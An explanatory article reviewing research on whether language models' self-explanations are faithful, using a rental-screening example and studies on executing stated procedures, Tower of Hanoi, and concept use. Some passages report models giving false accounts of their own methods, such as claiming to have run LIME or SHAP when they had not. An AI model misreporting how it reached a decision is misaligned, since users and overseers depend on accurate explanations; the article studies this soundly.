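# Whether a language model can faithfully re-execute the procedure it says it followed

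## What does it mean for a model to re-run the steps it reported?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. People use such models to classify, grade and screen, and often ask them afterwards how they arrived at an answer. The reply, which researchers call a self-explanation, usually reads like a method, with a comparison, then a check, then a verdict. It may not be true, because the model produces it in a further computation that starts from the answer already given. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation draws on whatever drove the decision. The model could put together a likely story from the answer alone.

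When a model explains its answers as a series of steps or a rule, someone can apply that explanation to new cases and check whether the results match the model's answers when it isn't told to use the explanation.

A model's stated procedure is the set of steps, or the rule, that it says it used. The executor is whatever carries out that procedure on an input, whether the same model, another model, a person or a program. The executed answer is the answer the executor reaches. The direct answer is the one the model gives without being told to follow any stated procedure.

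### The test, and one applicant who fails it

In its full form the test runs as follows.

1. The model answers one or more questions directly.
2. The model states the steps or the rule behind its answers.
3. An executor applies the stated procedure to new inputs.
4. The model answers the same new inputs directly, without the stated procedure in view, and the experimenter compares the two sets of answers.

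The inputs have to be new because a report given after an answer can fit that answer without describing how the model reached it. Suppose a letting agent uses a model to screen rental applications. The model approves someone with a steady job who earns 4,000 a month for a flat that costs 1,000. Asked why, it replies that it approves applicants whose income is at least three times the rent. That rule fits the decision, but so would "at least four times the rent" or "anyone with a steady job".

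A new applicant earns 3,000 and would pay 900 in rent. Three times 900 is 2,700, so under the stated rule she gets the flat. But the model refuses her when it is given her application with no mention of the rule.

Under a four-times rule she would need 3,600 and would fail, so her case distinguishes the two rules. A discriminating input is one on which two candidate procedures give different answers. An applicant with the same rent and an income of 6,000 a month passes under both rules, so a hundred applicants like that would produce perfect agreement but almost no information about which rule the model follows.

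### Why the two answers can differ

The refusal has four possible causes, and only some of them count against the report.

The report may be false. Perhaps the model never compared income with rent and instead refuses people who have recently changed jobs, which the first applicant had not. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found real cases of false reports. It studied three models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, and examined the methods they said they used to work out which fields had mattered. ChatGPT-5 claimed to have used formal explanation algorithms. Llama-3.1-8B named a different method from one record to the next, including variants of LIME and SHAP, which require re-running a model on many altered inputs. None of the three models had run any such algorithm.

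The report may instead be incomplete. The model may apply the three-times rule but also refuse anyone with a missed payment on file. The first applicant had none, so the condition never came up. The line between incomplete and false is not sharp, since a report that omits the reason for most refusals is little better than an invented one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that every explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, which some inputs will always expose. They want researchers to grade how faithful an explanation is, and in which regions of the input space, instead of rejecting it over one counterexample. On that view, one refused applicant proves little, and researchers should look at how often such cases occur and among which applicants.

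An execution error is a slip in carrying out the steps, and it can occur in the executor's run or in the model's direct answer. The executor might multiply 900 by three and get 3,100. In the example the executor multiplied correctly, but if the model really uses the three-times rule, it may have made the same slip silently while producing its direct answer. In that case the report is true and the refusal is a mistake. Slips can also hide a disagreement. An executor that got 3,100 would have refused the applicant too, and the two answers would have matched only because of the error. Having a program apply the rule removes errors from the executor's run but not from the model's direct answer.

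Random variation is another possible explanation. Chat systems usually choose their words partly at random, and a trivial rewording can change the answer in a close case. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured this on a task similar to the rental one, predicting from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. They asked Llama 3.3 70B the question in 50 different wordings, with the randomness setting turned up. The predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary between yes and no. The new applicant's income is 3.3 times her rent, fairly close to the stated threshold, so noise is a plausible explanation in her case, though it would not be for someone earning 9,000.

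A model's reported procedure, like its answer, can vary between runs on the same input. In a small pilot described in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), a frontier model gave identical answers on the test cases in two calls with identical input, but the rules it stated in those calls gave different answers on 450 valid items. A single call would not have revealed this difference. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

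The agent can narrow down the causes. It can submit the same application ten times to see how much of the refusal is noise (how much agreement chance alone would produce is a separate statistical question). It can check the executor's arithmetic with a calculator. Changing one field at a time, first the payment record and then the job history, may reveal a condition missing from the reported procedure. An unreported slip inside the direct answer is harder to rule out, but slips should cause errors scattered across the difficult sums, whereas a different rule should cause errors that vary with some feature of the applicants.

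### Faithful, correct, plausible, self-consistent

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. In the example, the report is faithful if the comparison of income with three times the rent led to the approval.

Correctness concerns the task, so the three-times rule is a correct basis for decisions if tenants who meet it do pay. The researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts, warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the right answer. A model can reach a wrong answer and accurately describe how it got there.

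Plausibility is an explanation's power to convince, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines as independent of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. A letting agent would probably accept "three times the rent" because agents use that rule of thumb. But the rule's familiarity also makes the phrase poor evidence of what the model did, because a model that had read a great deal about renting could produce it however it had handled the application. Jacovi and Goldberg give the more serious case of a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

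A re-execution test measures self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's own outputs. A model that states the three-times rule and then refuses an applicant who satisfies it is inconsistent, whatever the cause. The term has other technical uses. It can refer to a prompting method that takes a majority vote over several attempts at a problem. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses it for a match between the parts of the input that drive the decision and the parts that drive the explanation, which no reader could judge from the text alone.

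Papers often still call the result faithfulness. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ask a model to edit a résumé so that its hiring verdict would change, and count the explanation as faithful if the model's verdict on the edited résumé does change. In the vocabulary above, this measures self-consistency. Researchers disagree about whether any test on outputs can establish faithfulness, and *What Would Falsify It?* argues that none can.

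Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers from its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures it by how many more answers other models predict correctly when given the explanations. Privileged access is information about a model's processing that is available to the model but not to an observer with the same behavioural data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests for it by checking whether a model predicts the effects of interventions on itself better than a different model does. If a stranger who read the agent's file of past approvals would also have guessed "three times the rent", the agent's report could be accurate without privileged access.

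### Written reasoning and immediate answers

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the model had first written that three times 1,000 is 3,000 and that 4,000 is more, anyone could check its later report against that text. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) runs this kind of check by giving a judge model the question, the reasoning and the explanation shown to the user. The judge marks the explanation as consistent or inconsistent with the reasoning. It is told to look for cases where the model guesses during its reasoning and then presents the user with a careful derivation.

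When a model answers at once, without writing out its reasoning, its report of the steps it followed is a post-hoc explanation of calculations inside the network. The re-execution test is more useful in this case because there is less other evidence of how the model reached its answer.

A match between a model's report and its written reasoning shows only that the two texts agree. Citing 2023 experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) notes that features planted in a prompt can bias a chain of thought, so the written reasoning does not always cause the answer.

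The model may also work differently when it writes out its steps than when it answers immediately. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) uses small arithmetic problems with an intermediate value. A model that writes a chain of thought can write down that value and use it, while one that answers immediately has to form the value internally or find a shortcut around it. Qwen2.5-7B got 69% of 12,000 such problems right without writing anything down. A description that is true of the written solution need not be true of the immediate one, which complicates the comparison in step 4. Executing a stated procedure normally means writing the steps out, so if the direct answers came without any writing, a disagreement may reflect the change of mode as much as any fault in the report. An experimenter therefore needs to record whether the model reasoned in writing before its direct answers.

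### One conversation or several

A model's output depends on everything earlier in the conversation. If the agent asks about the new applicant immediately after the model has stated its rule, the model can read the rule in the conversation and apply it. It approves her and the answers agree, but the agent has learned only that the model can follow an instruction. Madsen and colleagues therefore insist on a new chat session for the re-check.

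Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much seeing the earlier conversation affects a model's answers. Each model answered a question, rewrote it so that the answer would become a given target, and then answered the same rewritten question with and without the earlier turns in context. On grade-school maths problems, Mistral-Small-24B hit the target 0% of the time without the earlier turns and 86% of the time with them. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 13% and 61%.

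The effect does not always go in that direction. On yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 90% in a fresh context to 77% when the context included the earlier turns. So researchers cannot subtract a standard correction, and they need to collect direct answers in a conversation that does not contain the report.

A model can hardly explain an answer that isn't in its context, so the request for a report should include the original answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of asking ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to rewrite an input so that their verdict on it would change. Keeping the original answer and the rewrite in one dialogue produced the highest rate of changed verdicts in 12 of 20 settings.

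The executor can apply the rule in the original conversation or in a fresh one, but these test different things. In the original conversation, it sees the earlier applicants and verdicts, and may imitate them or use them to fill gaps in the rule. In a fresh conversation, it has only the rule and the new application, so the test will reveal a gap such as not specifying whether income means before or after tax.

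Some studies have the model state its rule and give its answers in a single reply. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, showed GPT-4 labelled examples of coloured shapes, then had it write down the labelling rule and label new shapes. When they translated the stated rules into Python and ran the code, it agreed with 96.3% of GPT-4's labels for rules built from "and", "or" and "not". They conclude that the rule and the labels most likely stem from a common representation. But the labels came after the rule, so GPT-4 may have been applying what it had just written, and its labels are not direct answers in the sense used above. Asking for the rule may also have changed the labels. Over the last quarter of the shapes, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time without the request and 93.4% with it.

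### What different studies compare

Few studies run all four steps, and much apparent disagreement between them comes from what each one compares with what.

Some studies compare the answer reached by executing the steps with the correct answer. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) has a model write its solution as steps, without intermediate numbers or a result. GPT-4o-mini then carries out the steps using arithmetic tools, without seeing the original problem. This recovered the correct answer for 98.1% of the grade-school maths problems that the model had originally solved; for questions that require looking up facts from several sources, the figure was 38.5%. The method shows whether the steps are enough to solve the problem, but it is a poor guide to whether the model followed them. A model that used a bad rule and reported it accurately would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping correct answers out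 of faithfulness tests for much the same reason.

Comparing the executed answer with the direct answer gives evidence about the report itself. Jacovi and Goldberg use the established term "fidelity" for how often an explanation that can make decisions reproduces the model's decisions. The Python check on GPT-4's rules is a comparison of this kind, subject to the reservation about its labels.

Other studies leave out self-report and compare the model's answer with a program's output, which tests execution alone. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gives a model a procedure and instructs it to act as a deterministic executor, without skipping, reordering or optimising anything. Its sample procedure applies five lines of arithmetic to the numbers 5 and 8 and ends at 40. Any other result is an execution error, because the procedure doesn't come from a self-report that could be false.

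The experiments with rewritten questions don't exactly fit any of these descriptions, because they don't involve executing a stated procedure. The model predicts that a particular edit would produce a particular answer, and the researchers compare this prediction with its direct answer to the edited input. In an example from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B had to rewrite a problem about the weight of a gift box so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given the problem afresh.

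## How reliably can models carry out a written procedure?

Researchers measure execution errors separately from false reports by giving a model a procedure that someone else wrote and checking its result against the correct one.

In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could carry out 30 textbook algorithms, including bubble sort, binary search and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. They rewrote each algorithm as numbered English steps with explicit jumps between them, and had the models print the current values as they went. Their prompts banned words such as "repeat" and "continue" because models used them to skip steps. GPT-4 solved all 260 problems for 26 of the algorithms. Two GPT-3.5 models averaged about 35%, partly because the longer runs exceeded the amount of text they could handle.

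The perfect score came from small inputs, typically nine or ten items for simple algorithms and four or five for complex ones. Ten problems per algorithm is also a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 74% would get all ten right about one time in twenty. GPT-4's average fell to 65.4% when Zheng and colleagues replaced the English steps with Python code for the same algorithm.

On the other four algorithms, which need heavier arithmetic, all three models scored 0%. GPT-4 followed the steps in order but still got every answer wrong, because it guessed the numbers it couldn't calculate and carried on as if the guesses were right.

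### Longer procedures with simpler steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, the source of the five-line arithmetic procedure described earlier, tests much longer procedures. Each one starts with two numbers, S1 and S2. Every further line adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values and stores the result under the next label. If S1 is 8 and S2 is 7, then S3 = S1 + S2 gives 15, and S4 = S3 − S2 gives 8. The model has to return the last value.

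The study varies the number of steps (from 5 to 95), the operations, the size and type of the starting numbers, and the "look-back", which is how many lines back a step's inputs may come from. It tests 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 55,000 problems. The models range from 1.5 billion to more than a trillion parameters.

On average, models' first answers were correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. Over all lengths, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did best with 60%, while Mistral-7B got 1.5%. Models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Part of the difficulty was the size of the numbers, since some of the repeated multiplications produced results above 10^190. The range of the starting values and the choice between whole numbers and decimals changed scores by only a few points.

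Many of the failures were missing answers rather than arithmetic slips. Between 5 and 95 steps, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 points. Since a missing answer counts as wrong, this could explain at most 25 of the 43 points of lost accuracy.

Models also skipped steps. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of outputs with exactly the required number of steps dropped by 57 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. But the study counted steps by searching for the word "Step" followed by a number, so it would have missed calculations that a model laid out differently.

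Other outputs gave an answer too early. On a procedure with inputs 8 and 7, Mistral-7B first answered 12, worked through the lines correctly to reach 8, and then gave 12 again. Models very rarely recovered from a wrong early answer, and accepting a correct answer anywhere in the output barely changed average accuracy. Early answers aren't necessarily bad, since the best-scoring model, gpt-oss-120b, often answered immediately without showing any steps.

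Raising the look-back from one to seven cut average accuracy by almost 24 points. This drop is consistent with models losing track of values they computed several lines earlier, though the study didn't look inside the models to check.

The prompt may have caused some of these failures. It contains one instruction to give every intermediate step and another to output only the final answer, so a model that left out the steps was still following one of the instructions. In one output, Olmo-3-7B-Think gave the answer 42, the number in the prompt's formatting example. The study left out commercial frontier models, so its averages are a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do.

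### How errors compound

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, or 127 for seven disks.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the model never repairs a mistake, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. A model completes the seven-disk puzzle about 28% of the time if its success rate per move is 0.99, and about 88% of the time if that rate is 0.999. Adding a disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success, which at 0.99 per move falls from 28% to about 8%.

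In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. The result is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 0.99 accuracy and 693 at 0.999. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would be hard to detect in a short test, but it lets a model complete procedures ten times as long.

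The formula assumes that every step is equally hard for every model being averaged, which isn't true of the results in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. An accuracy of 63% at five steps implies a p of about 0.91. At that rate, about one 95-step run in 6,500 would succeed, but one in five did. This is probably because the average combines weak models that fail at almost any length with strong ones that rarely slip, and easy additions with huge multiplications. The successes at 95 steps come mostly from the strong models and the easy operations. An average like this can't be used to predict how a particular model will do.

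Step accuracy also changes within a single run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of making an error within 15 turns.

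To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to vary how many of its totals were wrong. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text is one cause. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, so mistakes in the record make new ones more likely. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, violates the assumption that steps are independent.

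Self-conditioning also affected larger models, but not "thinking" models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Thinking models also completed far more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

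The best-known debate about execution began when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain size. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding and jumping. For these two, they also tested the models with the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size. They found this surprising because following a method should take much less work than discovering one, and they concluded that the models are limited in following logical steps.

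Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test mostly measured how willing and able models were to write very long lists. In someone else's replication, a model had broken off with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also rejected the argument that compounding errors make failure on long answers inevitable. By that argument, a model that gets 99.99% of tokens (small pieces of text) right has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Lawsen thought the argument wrongly assumes that models can't recognise their own limits and adapt to them.

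Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a Lua program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models wrote the program with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

The Lua result is good evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out, because the computer running the program makes all the moves. For a re-execution test, knowing a method and carrying it out are separate abilities, and Shojaee and colleagues were measuring the second.

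The argument about length doesn't explain why models make wrong moves early in a puzzle. Lawsen estimates that a budget of 64,000 tokens has room for the moves of a 12- or 13-disk puzzle, and he concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks. He attributes this to models cutting their answers short well before they had to. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

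Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures. They set DeepSeek-R1 to always pick the most probable token, and it collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random choice.

Independent errors can't account for a collapse this steep. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly. If we take that to mean 95% of the time, the formula predicts about 66% for eight disks, but almost none of the solutions in the model's reasoning were correct with eight or more disks.

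### What newer models do

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, on the same two puzzles. They put the best strategy in the prompt and asked for the resulting board after each move, so they could tell whether an error came from choosing the wrong move or updating the board incorrectly. They also tried running each step in a fresh call that contained only the current position, which generally worked better than one long reply.

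In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate on individual steps was at most 8% for puzzles of up to 12 disks. When errors are this infrequent, a model can attempt each step several times and take the majority answer. In Checker Jumping, most steps almost never went wrong, but in the larger puzzles a few went wrong more than half the time. The model tended to make the same mistake on each attempt at these steps, so majority voting often selects that mistake. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side but only 16% with 12.

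The models usually went wrong when updating the board. They chose a legal move, then dropped or added a checker while copying out a long row of the same colour. The hard steps mostly differed from model to model, which suggests that they reflect quirks of each model more than the difficulty of the puzzle.

Whether a model gets a hard step right can depend on where in the procedure it starts. On one 15-a-side puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier.

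Pushkin and Abbé used this to design a remedy. When attempts at a step disagree, the model predicts eight steps ahead from both the current position and the one before, and a vote among the overlapping predictions settles the disagreement. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of the 17-a-side puzzles, which take 323 moves each. A model can carry out hundreds of steps of a supplied method with this much support, but otherwise a single step that it reliably gets wrong is enough to spoil the run.

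### "Comprehension without competence"

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) argues that models can explain procedures perfectly and still be unable to execute them. In the paper's opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it describes the correct method and correctly works through the same two numbers as an example.

Zhang proposes that training on text teaches a model to describe a calculation and to perform it as two unconnected skills. The evidence comes from LLaMA2-7B-chat, an older and fairly small model. Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction, an equation and a sentence about a practical situation. The model's internal representations of the instructions formed clusters well away from those of the other two forms.

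This is weak evidence for the claim. Texts that explain a method have different content from texts that give a result, so a model would probably represent them differently in any case. The distance between the clusters also doesn't show that instructions can't guide a calculation. Instructions clearly did guide calculations in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, since GPT-4 did much better with detailed English steps than with the equivalent code.

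Zhang also makes the stronger argument that the architecture of these networks rules out reliable execution. This argument applies most directly to a model that has to produce a result immediately. Zhang cites a proof that writing down intermediate steps greatly extends what such networks can compute, and excludes tools and explicit reasoning aids from the analysis. Zhang expects reasoning models to have similar limits but doesn't test this.

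The results of Sinha and colleagues fit the narrow version of the claim and count against the broad one. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four additions in a single reply without writing out its steps, but GPT-5 could do over 2,000 when it wrote them out. The size of the gap between explaining a procedure and executing it therefore depends heavily on whether the model can write out its steps, though the gap hasn't disappeared in models that can. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models that wrote programs for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, but even with its reasoning switched on, it failed to list the moves for eight disks.

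### What an execution error says about the report

A model that fails to carry out its stated steps in a re-execution test may still have reported them accurately. Suppose a model accurately reports a 20-step method and then carries it out with 99% accuracy per step. Only about 82% of its runs will be free of errors, so nearly one in five new inputs could produce a disagreement.

Researchers can estimate this effect by giving the same executor procedures of similar length and difficulty from another source and checking the results with a program. The estimate is rough, since a model may handle rules it wrote itself differently. But if the self-reported procedures produce no more disagreement than the others, the disagreement is little evidence against the report.

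Many self-reported procedures have far fewer than 20 steps. "Income at least three times the rent" takes one multiplication and one comparison. A model with 99% accuracy per step would get both right about 98% of the time. If a letting agent's model often refused applicants who pass that rule, execution errors would be a poor explanation.

Running the steps again won't always reveal an execution error, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Mistakes can also follow a pattern. The checker errors were concentrated on boards with long rows of one colour, so someone who saw only the final answers might conclude that the model was using a different rule for those boards. A researcher can distinguish an execution error from a different rule by comparing each of the model's intermediate values with a program's and finding the first wrong one.

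Sometimes, though, a model's inability to carry out the steps is evidence against its claim that it followed them. Suppose a model answers questions immediately, without written working, and then says it went through ten steps. If it can't complete those steps when it has to answer immediately, but its original answers were mostly right, it probably reached them in some other way.

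## Can a model apply its own written rule to new cases?

In a re-execution test, the model has to write the procedure itself, unlike in the execution tests described so far. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*. GPT-4 worked out a rule from a few examples, and then either a program or GPT-4 itself applied the rule to cases not used to write it.

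### Rules that GPT-4 worked out from examples

The tasks came from four datasets. In ACRE, GPT-4 saw which groups of objects switched on a light and had to identify the objects responsible. In MiniSCAN, it wrote a small grammar for translating made-up words into sequences of colours. List Functions required a rule that turns one list of numbers into another, and MiniARC required a rule that turns one 5×5 grid of coloured cells into another.

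For each task, GPT-4 proposed five rules, and a program counted how many examples each rule fit. If the best rule failed on some examples, the researchers sent those back to GPT-4 and asked for a new rule, for up to three rounds.

Suppose the example turns the list [9, 7, 1, 8, 2, 3] into [7, 1, 8]. The rule "remove the first element and the last two elements" fits, and applying it to the new list [3, 8, 2, 5, 4] gives [8, 2]. The rule "keep the second, third and fourth elements" also fits the example but gives [8, 2, 5] on the new list, so the new list is a discriminating input.

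When GPT-4 applied a rule, its prompt contained the rule and the new input but not the original examples, so it couldn't imitate them. For the lists and grids, a language model also had to translate the English rule into Python before a computer could run it as a program. The translation probably had little effect on accuracy, because rules that GPT-4 wrote directly in Python did about as well on the lists (72.5% of unseen cases right, compared with 71.2% for translated rules).

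The table gives the share of unseen cases that each executor got right, and the share of tasks in which it got every unseen case right.

| Dataset | Cases right, program | Cases right, GPT-4 | Whole tasks right, program | Whole tasks right, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 82.5% | 77.8% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3% | 67.6% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| List Functions | 71.2% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
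| MiniARC | 18.7% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

The fall from 93% to 68% on single MiniSCAN cases is a fairer measure of how badly GPT-4 applied its grammars than the best-known result, the fall from 85% to zero on whole tasks. A task counts as correct only if all ten of its unseen cases are right. An executor that gets each case right 67.6% of the time, independently, would get all ten right in only about 2% of tasks. The program's mistakes cluster in the tasks where the grammar is bad, so it still gets all ten right in most tasks.

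The drop is still large, and the form of the rules may explain much of it. One rule in a grammar might be that "siun" means BLUE, and another that any phrase followed by "mcneilt" means that phrase three times, so "siun mcneilt" means BLUE BLUE BLUE. Longer commands nest these rules, and each rule has a priority that determines which to apply first. GPT-4 normally had to give the result immediately, but adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt didn't help, and neither did a majority vote over five attempts. The gap also appeared with other models of the time. Claude 2 got 4% of MiniSCAN cases right with its own grammars, while a program using the same grammars got 41%.

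Qiu and colleagues call it counterintuitive that a model can find a rule and then fail to apply it, since people can normally use a rule they have found. But they compared two executors on the same rules, which can't show whether GPT-4 applies its own rules any worse than it would apply someone else's. The result may therefore be another example of the model's general limits in executing rules.

They also noticed that GPT-4 tended to revise a failing rule by adding an exception for the example it had got wrong. For instance, after "remove the value 2" failed, it proposed removing the value 6 if there was one and otherwise the value 2. A rule patched this way can fit all the examples and still fail on new cases, no matter who carries it out.

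GPT-4 did best on MiniARC when it answered directly from the examples, without any rule. It got 33.1% of the unseen grids right this way, compared with 18.7% when a program applied the rules GPT-4 wrote, so at least some of its direct answers can't have come from those rules.

All these results come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and other models from that time. Reasoning models have since carried out far longer procedures by writing out the steps, so the MiniSCAN figures are a poor guide to current models.

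### Defining a concept and using it

A definition is also a rule, though a model usually learns it from text rather than working it out. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

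Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, nine concepts from game theory, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers marked 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to decide whether an example fits the concept, write an example that meets extra conditions, and edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting.

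The models got about 28% of the classifications, 40% of the written examples and 40% of the edits wrong. The paper reports the classification score as 0.55 because it doubles that error rate, so that a score of 1 means no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people don't fail in this way. They say exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a well-chosen set of questions can rule them all out. They call such a set a keystone and treat a correct definition as one. If a model passes the keystone but still misuses the concept, they say it has potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

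*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the premise on the grounds that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study has no human baseline to show how often. The post also objects that doubling the rates inflates them. To correct for this, it halves all three columns, but the paper doubled only the classification rates, so the post reports 20% for writing and editing when the true figure is 40%. The post still treats the results as some evidence of poor generalisation, and offers a guess that people would fail less often.

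Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They simulated a stricter keystone, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found that it predicted later success only slightly better. They also respond to the worry that the tasks are hard by giving examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. But they picked those examples to make this point, so the examples can't replace testing people on the whole set.

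The quality of the marking also varies between subjects. For the psychological biases, models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, and the models' classification error rates were highest in this subject, between 31% and 41%. Game theory has clear answers, and DeepSeek-R1 got only 9% of those classifications wrong. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time when writing a game-theory example for a concept they had defined correctly. Those prompts added conditions, such as making every payoff different, so some failures may come from the conditions rather than the concept.

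The study is only indirect evidence about re-execution. Its classification question includes the concept's name but not the model's definition, so a model that answers wrongly may not have used the definition. In a re-execution test, the executor is given the rule. A model's correct statement of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, but the model might still follow the rule when told to.

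A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to this question because it compares each model with itself. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then judged in a separate query whether each of their own texts was an example. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. These figures are again half those in the paper, which doubles the rates.

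DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself 2% of the time but got 52% of its edits wrong in the main test. The two figures come from different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they show how a model can be consistent about a concept and still misapply it.

### Reaching a conclusion and acting on it

To apply a rule, an agent (a model that chooses actions in an environment) has to draw the right conclusion from it and then act on that conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two steps separately in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker, played by agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or DeepSeek-Reasoner.

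To test whether agents act on their conclusions, Wang compared each agent's stated decision with the move it made. The mismatch rate depended almost entirely on how he extracted the stated decision. When he searched the agent's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one, Haiku's move contradicted its stated decision 26.4% of the time and Flash-Lite's 22.0% of the time. When he instead asked the agent to state its decision on a separate line with a fixed label, Haiku's rate fell to 0.7% and Flash-Lite's to 1.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate with this second method was 1.4%, although only 62% of its responses contained the labelled line.

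The phrase search fails because an agent often mentions several moves in its reasoning. If it writes "I should raise, though with a weaker hand it would be best to call", the search records a decision to call, and the raise that follows looks like a contradiction. The search also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

A re-execution study that extracts answers from free text could make the same error and report disagreement in a quarter of cases when there is almost none. Wang limits the warning to this kind of parsing and notes that the best-known findings of unfaithful reasoning came from controlled changes to the prompt, a method that doesn't have this weakness.

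The 1% figure is less impressive than it looks, though, because the agent writes the labelled decision just before the move, in the same reply, and only has to copy one word.

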